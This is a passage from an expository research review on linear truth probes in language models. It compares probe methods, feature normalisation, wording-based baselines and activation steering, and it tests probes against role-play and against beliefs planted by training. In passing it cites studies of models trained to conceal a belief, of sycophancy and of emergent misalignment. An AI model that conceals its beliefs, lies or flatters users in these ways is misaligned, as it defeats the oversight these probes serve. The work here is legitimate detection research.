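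Logistic regression starts out the same way: with weights of zero and equal numbers of true and false items, the first step of gradient descent goes exactly along the difference of class means. Further training on the misclassified items then reduces the distractor's weight until the probe classifies every item correctly. Stopping early or penalising the weights very heavily keeps logistic regression close to class means. Restricting a labelled probe in this way makes it depend more on the sizes of the features. The top principal component depends on them entirely, because it doesn't use the labels.

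A more flexible probe would not change the results in the first two rows. Those training sets contain every combination of t and s, so any probe that fits them must follow truth, whether it is linear or has three hidden layers. In the last row, the two features agree on every training item. A more flexible probe could follow either one, because the labels fit both equally well.

Class means probably did so well in practice because truth was among the largest features that correlated with the labels, while logistic regression also used smaller features specific to the training statements. The restriction that discards these smaller features would also discard a faintly represented belief.

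A random direction is the most restricted probe of all, since none of its weights depend on the data. Roger's random probes still averaged 75% on some easy datasets. A rough calculation (not Roger's) shows how prominent a feature must be for this to happen. Suppose truth changes the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair by +α or −α along one direction. Everything else adds normally distributed variation, with a total variance of V spread over many directions. With the better of the two assignments of "true" and "false", the average accuracy of a random probe is then

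½ + arctan(α/√V)/π.

This equals 75% when α² = V, that is, when truth accounts for half of the variation in the differences. The average falls to about 60% if truth accounts for 10% of the variation, and to about 53% if it accounts for 1%. The formula applies to any feature, so if a distractor accounted for half of the variation, random probes would predict it with an average accuracy of 75%.

### Beliefs that a linear probe would miss

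Restricting a probe to linear maps can also make it too weak. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. A probe with one hidden layer read the state of the board from the transformer's activations much more accurately than a linear probe did. On an untrained copy of the transformer, adding the hidden layer made almost no difference, so the improvement depended on something the transformer had learned.

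Nanda and colleagues later found, however, that the board was linearly represented. The two findings are compatible if the transformer records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. Whether the piece is black is then the exclusive-or of that record and whose turn it is, so a linear probe can detect "mine" but not "black". A truth probe could fail for a similar reason if the model stores a judgement that has to be combined with other information to give the yes or no that people want. In the small model of Ravfogel and colleagues, linear probes could not detect truth before normalisation.

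Some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call such a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. To look for examples, they grouped similar directions found by sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many directions with only a few active at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in their usual order. The two coordinates for the days in GPT-2 shared about 0.95 bits of information even at the rotation that made them most independent. By changing the activations, they also found evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

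When a model represents the days of the week as a circle, a linear probe can still separate any run of neighbouring days from the others. It could detect "Saturday or Sunday", but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". Of the 128 ways to sort the seven days into two groups, a linear probe can produce 44.

The statement "Two days after Monday is Wednesday" is harder. Suppose the activation stores the correct day at angle a on one circle and the claimed day at angle b on another. The statement is true when cos(a − b) = 1, and

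cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b.

A linear probe can't multiply these entries, but a small network can learn to approximate the products. If the network succeeds where the linear probe fails, it may have read a verdict that the model had stored in a nonlinear form, or it may have compared the two days itself. We can't tell which, as with "3 + 4 = 7".

There is no comparable evidence that truth forms a circle, but it does seem to occupy more than one dimension. Bürger and colleagues needed two directions to handle negated statements. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a third class for statements that a model has no basis for classifying as true or false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. They trained a separate linear classifier for each class and tested 16 models. They report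 that the models do not encode truth and falsehood as exact opposites and that the third class has its own signal.

If such statements lay halfway between false and true along a single direction, no linear probe could pick them out, just as no single threshold separates 7 from both 6 and 8. A linear probe that does pick them out must therefore be using at least a second dimension, though it may be detecting a reaction to unfamiliar names rather than an absence of belief. All three classifiers are linear, so picking out these statements doesn't require hidden layers. An ordinary truth probe has only one output, so it can't distinguish a model with no view from one whose evidence is evenly balanced, and it may confidently label either kind of statement true or false.

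### What capacity controls

A probe's capacity limits which calculations it can do and how many arbitrary labels it can memorise. When the probe can read two features that both fit the training labels, which one it uses depends on how far each feature moves the activations and on how training proceeds, not on the probe's capacity. The most reliable way to change this is to include labelled training examples for which the two features predict different labels.

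The results with real models fit this account. When the training statements stayed the same, adding hidden layers changed little, whereas adding negated statements largely fixed a failure in both networks and linear probes. The missing comparison would be easy to make with the models that Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned. One could train Azaria and Mitchell's network and a linear probe on Alice's questions at the same layer, then test both on Bob's. This would show whether extra capacity makes a probe more likely to match the model's output instead of the truth.

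## What further evidence could show that a direction carries belief?

If a probe's capacity doesn't determine which feature it detects, researchers need further evidence to distinguish belief from the other features it could detect. They have tried removing those features from the activations, measuring how well the wording alone predicts the labels, shifting activations to see whether the output changes, and varying the training data. Each method rules out some wrong explanations of a probe's accuracy but not others.

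### Removing prominent features

CCS found "Banana" through the combination of the inserted word with the appended answer, which survives ordinary centring. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, remove this combination without knowing about the word:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Sort the averages into clusters, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
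3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "positive" activations, then do the same for the "negative" ones.
4. Train CCS, or take the top principal component, on the result.

To see why this works, suppose an activation has four entries, each +1 or −1: the inserted word, the appended answer, the product of these two, and truth. The inserted word is the same in both halves of a pair, while the other three entries change sign and cancel in the average, so the clusters are "Banana" and "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, the product is +1 for every "positive" text, so centring sets it to zero. Truth is +1 for some of those texts and −1 for others, so centring does not remove it.

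The same argument applies to Alice's stated opinion. If the clusters divide by what Alice said, the "positive" texts in each cluster either all agree with her or all disagree, so centring removes the agreement.

But it could also remove information about truth. Whether a film review is favourable is the same in both halves of a pair, just like "Banana". If the averages clustered by that, every "positive" text in the favourable cluster would be true, and the third step would delete the feature the probe is meant to find. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the averages must contain no information about the answer, and say this seems to hold in practice.

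They report these accuracies for Mistral-7B on film reviews, where logistic regression with labels reached 0.94 with the random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion:

| Distractor | Top component, ordinary centring | Top component, by cluster | CCS, ordinary centring | CCS, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

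The test activations had only ordinary centring, so the probes worked on new texts without knowing their cluster. However, the distractors were weaker here than in the original experiments. Alice's opinion pushed most CCS probes on Mistral-7B to chance, but only a few of them predicted her verdict. Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the earlier DBpedia result on three models. The same normalisation hardly helped Canavan and colleagues.

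Removing clusters does not stop a probe from picking up a simulated character's knowledge. Laurito and colleagues repeated the Professor Smith experiment on Mistral-7B, using claims that included common misconceptions. The top component scored 0.66 with the plain prompt and 0.79 with each of the two prompts that warned against myths, and removing clusters changed none of these scores. Logistic regression, which uses labels, scored 0.81 with all three prompts, so it could read the answers equally well without the warning. This weakens the defence that the warning helps the model work out the answers. The prompt seems to have changed which feature was prominent.

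### A floor from the wording alone

Some probes may succeed because the words of a statement give its label away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this by training classifiers on the text without any language model. Their inputs are n-grams, which are short runs of characters or words. The best classifier's accuracy is the floor, and a truth probe gets credit only for what it adds:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

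On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the floor is close to chance, but it is 0.99 for "larger than" statements and 0.97 for "smaller than" statements. A classifier can score this high by learning, for example, that a "larger than" statement is usually true if it starts with a big number. A near-perfect probe trained and tested on either of these two datasets therefore tells us almost nothing about the model.

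Transfer to a different dataset is a better test, since word patterns from one rarely help on another. Garg trained the text classifiers on the same source data as the published class-means probes for LLaMA-2:

| Training data → test data | Wording floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers → Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations → negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
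| Cities → negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger numbers → smaller numbers | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the probes recover (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94% of the possible improvement. Wording can't explain this result or the one in the row below.

The other two transfers are much less impressive. A rule based on big numbers gives exactly the wrong answers when "larger" becomes "smaller", and the 13-billion-parameter model's probe did almost as badly. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored far above that floor but barely above chance, although the two truth directions had looked aligned in that model. Garg doesn't compute a normalised score for these rows because a floor well below chance only shows that the cues reversed.

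Probes that supposedly read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation do worse on the same check. Their published accuracies are 0.94 to 0.98, and the text classifiers reach 0.92 to 0.98.

A score well above the floor rules out only what a classifier could learn from the probe's own training statements. The language model was also trained on web text, which can show how common a claim is, so the probe could still be detecting text likelihood or popular opinion rather than belief.

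### Shifting activations along the direction

Even a direction that perfectly separates true statements from false ones may have no effect on what the model does. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that a later layer can map two well-separated groups of activations to the same output, for example by multiplying both by zero. Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activations along it.

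Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this with attention heads, the parts of an attention step that gather information from other tokens separately. They trained a linear probe on every head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the best head's probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes, typically 48 of them. While the model writes its answer, the method changes each selected head's output x to

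x + ασθ

at every token. Here θ is the truth direction with length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α sets the strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the output moves by 3.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The main score, which rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, multiplies truthfulness by informativeness so that a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Li and colleagues also compared directions on LLaMA-7B, where the score was 30.5% with no shift, 31.2% with a random direction, 33.4% with a CCS direction, 34.8% with the probe's own weights and 42.3% with the difference of class means. So the choice of direction matters, but the probe's weights, which logistic regression learned for classifying answers, raised the score only a little more than a random direction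 did.

The most effective shifts were 15 to 20 standard deviations long, far outside the head's usual range. The model's response to shifts this large may not show how it uses ordinary values. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are better evidence in this respect, because the researchers scaled the shift to the gap between the average activations for true and false statements.

Later methods choose the shift more carefully. *Inference-Time Intervention* applies the same strength to every answer. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that this can spoil correct answers and proposes a strength that adapts to the answer. The method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raises the combined score of Llama-3-8B by about 17% while keeping over 96% of its answers informative.

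Intervention doesn't always work. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They shifted a single layer once, just before the answer began, by one to three standard deviations in either direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. They can't tell whether the direction plays no causal role or the shift was too limited. Failure would also be expected if a model had never learned the answer, because a signal that its guess is doubtful doesn't supply the right one.

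When shifting activations along a direction changes the model's answers, this is evidence that the model uses the direction, which is one of the four standards for belief. It doesn't show what the model uses the direction for. Suppose a model tends to agree with its users and has a direction that represents whether the user wants to hear "true". Shifting activations along this direction would change the model's answers, and would make them more accurate if its users were usually right. But we wouldn't call the direction the model's belief about the question.

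The TruthfulQA result has a similar possible explanation. Answers score well on the test when they avoid common misconceptions, and a prompt about a careful professor can also produce such answers. The shift may therefore make the model write like a careful person. The model must still contain the right answers for this to work, so the result is good evidence that it has knowledge it doesn't express, but weaker evidence that the shifted direction holds that knowledge.

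We can do better by asking for several kinds of answer after the same shift. If we increase each of the following features on a false statement, we would roughly expect these changes:

| Feature increased | Asked for an honest answer | Told to lie | Asked what most people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes the statement | "True" more often | "False" more often | Little change |
| Most people believe it | "True" more often, if the model relies on opinion | "False" more often, if the model relies on opinion | "True" more often |
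| The user wants to hear "true" | "True" more often | "True" more often | "True" more often |

The column for lies separates belief from sycophancy, because someone who wants to deceive you will deny what they believe. The last column separates belief from popular opinion. A direction that tracks an expert's opinion could still pass all three tests if the model bases its answers on that opinion.

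### What varied training data can cover

If researchers can name a property that a probe might track instead of truth, and can vary it independently of truth, they can choose training statements that separate the two. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) includes test statements that would be useful for this. For each of several historical figures, there are statements that are true or false today and that the figure would have accepted or rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted the false claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which can be compared with a false claim on a similar topic that he would have rejected. Training on all four combinations would prevent a probe from using Darwin's opinion as a substitute for truth.

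Features nobody has noticed could still mislead a probe. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of questions that begin with either "What" or "Why". Suppose 70% of the true items begin with "What" and 70% of the false ones with "Why". The opening word then has a correlation of 0.4 with truth. By the earlier formula, if the opening-word feature is more than about 1.6 times as large as the truth feature, a class-means probe will classify items by their opening word when the two features conflict. Logistic regression would probably resist this better, but the researcher would not learn of the problem from either method.

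Adding more topics and wordings makes such accidents less likely. But it can't separate truth from expert opinion, which would require labels that contradict the experts, or from the model's belief, which would require labels that follow the model's mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues raise the deeper worry that our concept of what we are looking for may be confused, in which case we would not know what to vary.

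### Three findings that would change the critics' minds

In a post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that CCS won't directly help with alignment at over 95%, and at 70% for the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency. They listed three findings that would make them substantially more hopeful about that class:

- a demonstration, from the model's inner workings, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates
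- an unsupervised loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found

They expected the demonstration to be difficult because a capable model can simulate many other agents, including some that are almost identical to it but wrong about the point in question. The model may represent what these agents know in much the same way as what it knows itself.

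Some experiments separate one party's beliefs from another's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B were given stories about a character with a false belief. Linear probes on attention heads could separately read what the character believed and what an all-knowing reader would know. Shifting activations along these directions changed performance on other tasks about beliefs. The models' representation of the reader's view was stable, but their representation of the character's view depended on details of the prompt that should not matter. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) likewise reads a protagonist's belief from the attention heads of a model that processes videos.

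These results show that a model can represent two views separately. But the story states the facts that the reader knows, so the probe for the reader's view may instead detect what the text says. Accurate probes for both views also don't show that the model marks either view as its own.

Sturgeon and colleagues come closer, because their test uses facts from the model's earlier training. They made Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and applied a linear truth probe to falsehoods that the characters would have believed. They scaled the probe scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also prefilled a false claim as the model's own reply, then tested whether the model would defend the claim when challenged and use it in later reasoning. For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes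 a model broadly harmful. There, they report the shift in probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people who committed them.

| Training | Shift in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

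After training on in-character answers, the model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, yet the probe score hardly changed. This is the best evidence so far that a truth direction can remain stable while a model expresses someone else's opinions. It doesn't meet Farquhar and colleagues' request, because it doesn't show where the model represents Darwin's view or how it treats that view differently from its own. The direction could also be tracking modern consensus, which role-play doesn't change.

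Two results count against a clean separation. Under all 15 characters, prompting lowered the probe's scores less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those it would have rejected, so the character's view has some effect on the scores. And after training on in-character answers, the once-popular falsehoods scored 0.43. The shift was 0.05, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before any role-play, already more than a third of the way to "true". The probe may partly respond to how plausible a claim sounds, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track coherence or likelihood.

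None of the work covered so far has produced the kind of loss Farquhar and colleagues describe. Cluster normalisation changes the activations and then applies the same losses as before. Schouten and Bloem's method still needed a person to pick out the useful direction on COPA using labels.

Researchers have made more progress on an objective check. Cooney trained models to hold and conceal a belief, so researchers can compare a probe's output with a known answer. Sturgeon and colleagues' behavioural tests provide another comparison. Deeper character training and emergent misalignment led models to defend false claims about equally often, but the probe's output shifted less than half as much after character training. The claims differed between the two cases, which may explain part of the gap. If it doesn't, the probe and the behavioural tests give different measures of how much the model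 believes the claims, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which is right.

### Checking one imagined probe

Suppose a researcher trains a class-means probe on 2,000 labelled statements about geography, biology and history. All the results below are invented.

| Check | Result | Excludes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statements on the same topics | 95% correct | Memorised labels | Wording and topic |
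| Wording floor for those statements | 60%, so the probe recovers 88% of the possible gain | Most word patterns | Features the model knows about |
| A new topic, half of it negated | 90% correct, with a floor of 50% | Topic and text likelihood | Popular opinion |
| Myths that the model rejects | 85% correct | Popular opinion | Expert opinion |
| A character who answers wrongly | 88% correct | The character's view and the coming answer | Expert opinion |
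| A shift of ordinary size | "True" more often when honest, "false" more often when lying | An unused feature, and sycophancy | Expert opinion that the model relies on |
| False beliefs planted by training | Says "false" for 42 of 60 | Belief, if the planting worked | Expert opinion |

The last check is needed because the model's belief and expert opinion agree in every earlier row, so the probe could be tracking either. Many researchers would stop before this check, since the earlier results are encouraging.

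For the last check, the researcher trains a copy of the model on documents that give false details about well-known places, such as the wrong opening date for a bridge, then keeps only the 60 claims that the copy still asserts when challenged and uses in its reasoning without a reminder. A probe that detects belief should classify these claims as true, but this one classifies most of them as false.

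Training may have rotated the copy's truth direction, as in Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned Llama, where the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. So the researcher retrains the probe on the copy's activations, using ordinary statements whose truth the copy still recognises. If the retrained probe still classifies 40 of the 60 claims as false, it most likely tracks what experts accept. Such a probe could help catch a model that repeats a known falsehood while playing a character, but the researcher shouldn't use it to find out what a model sincerely gets wrong.
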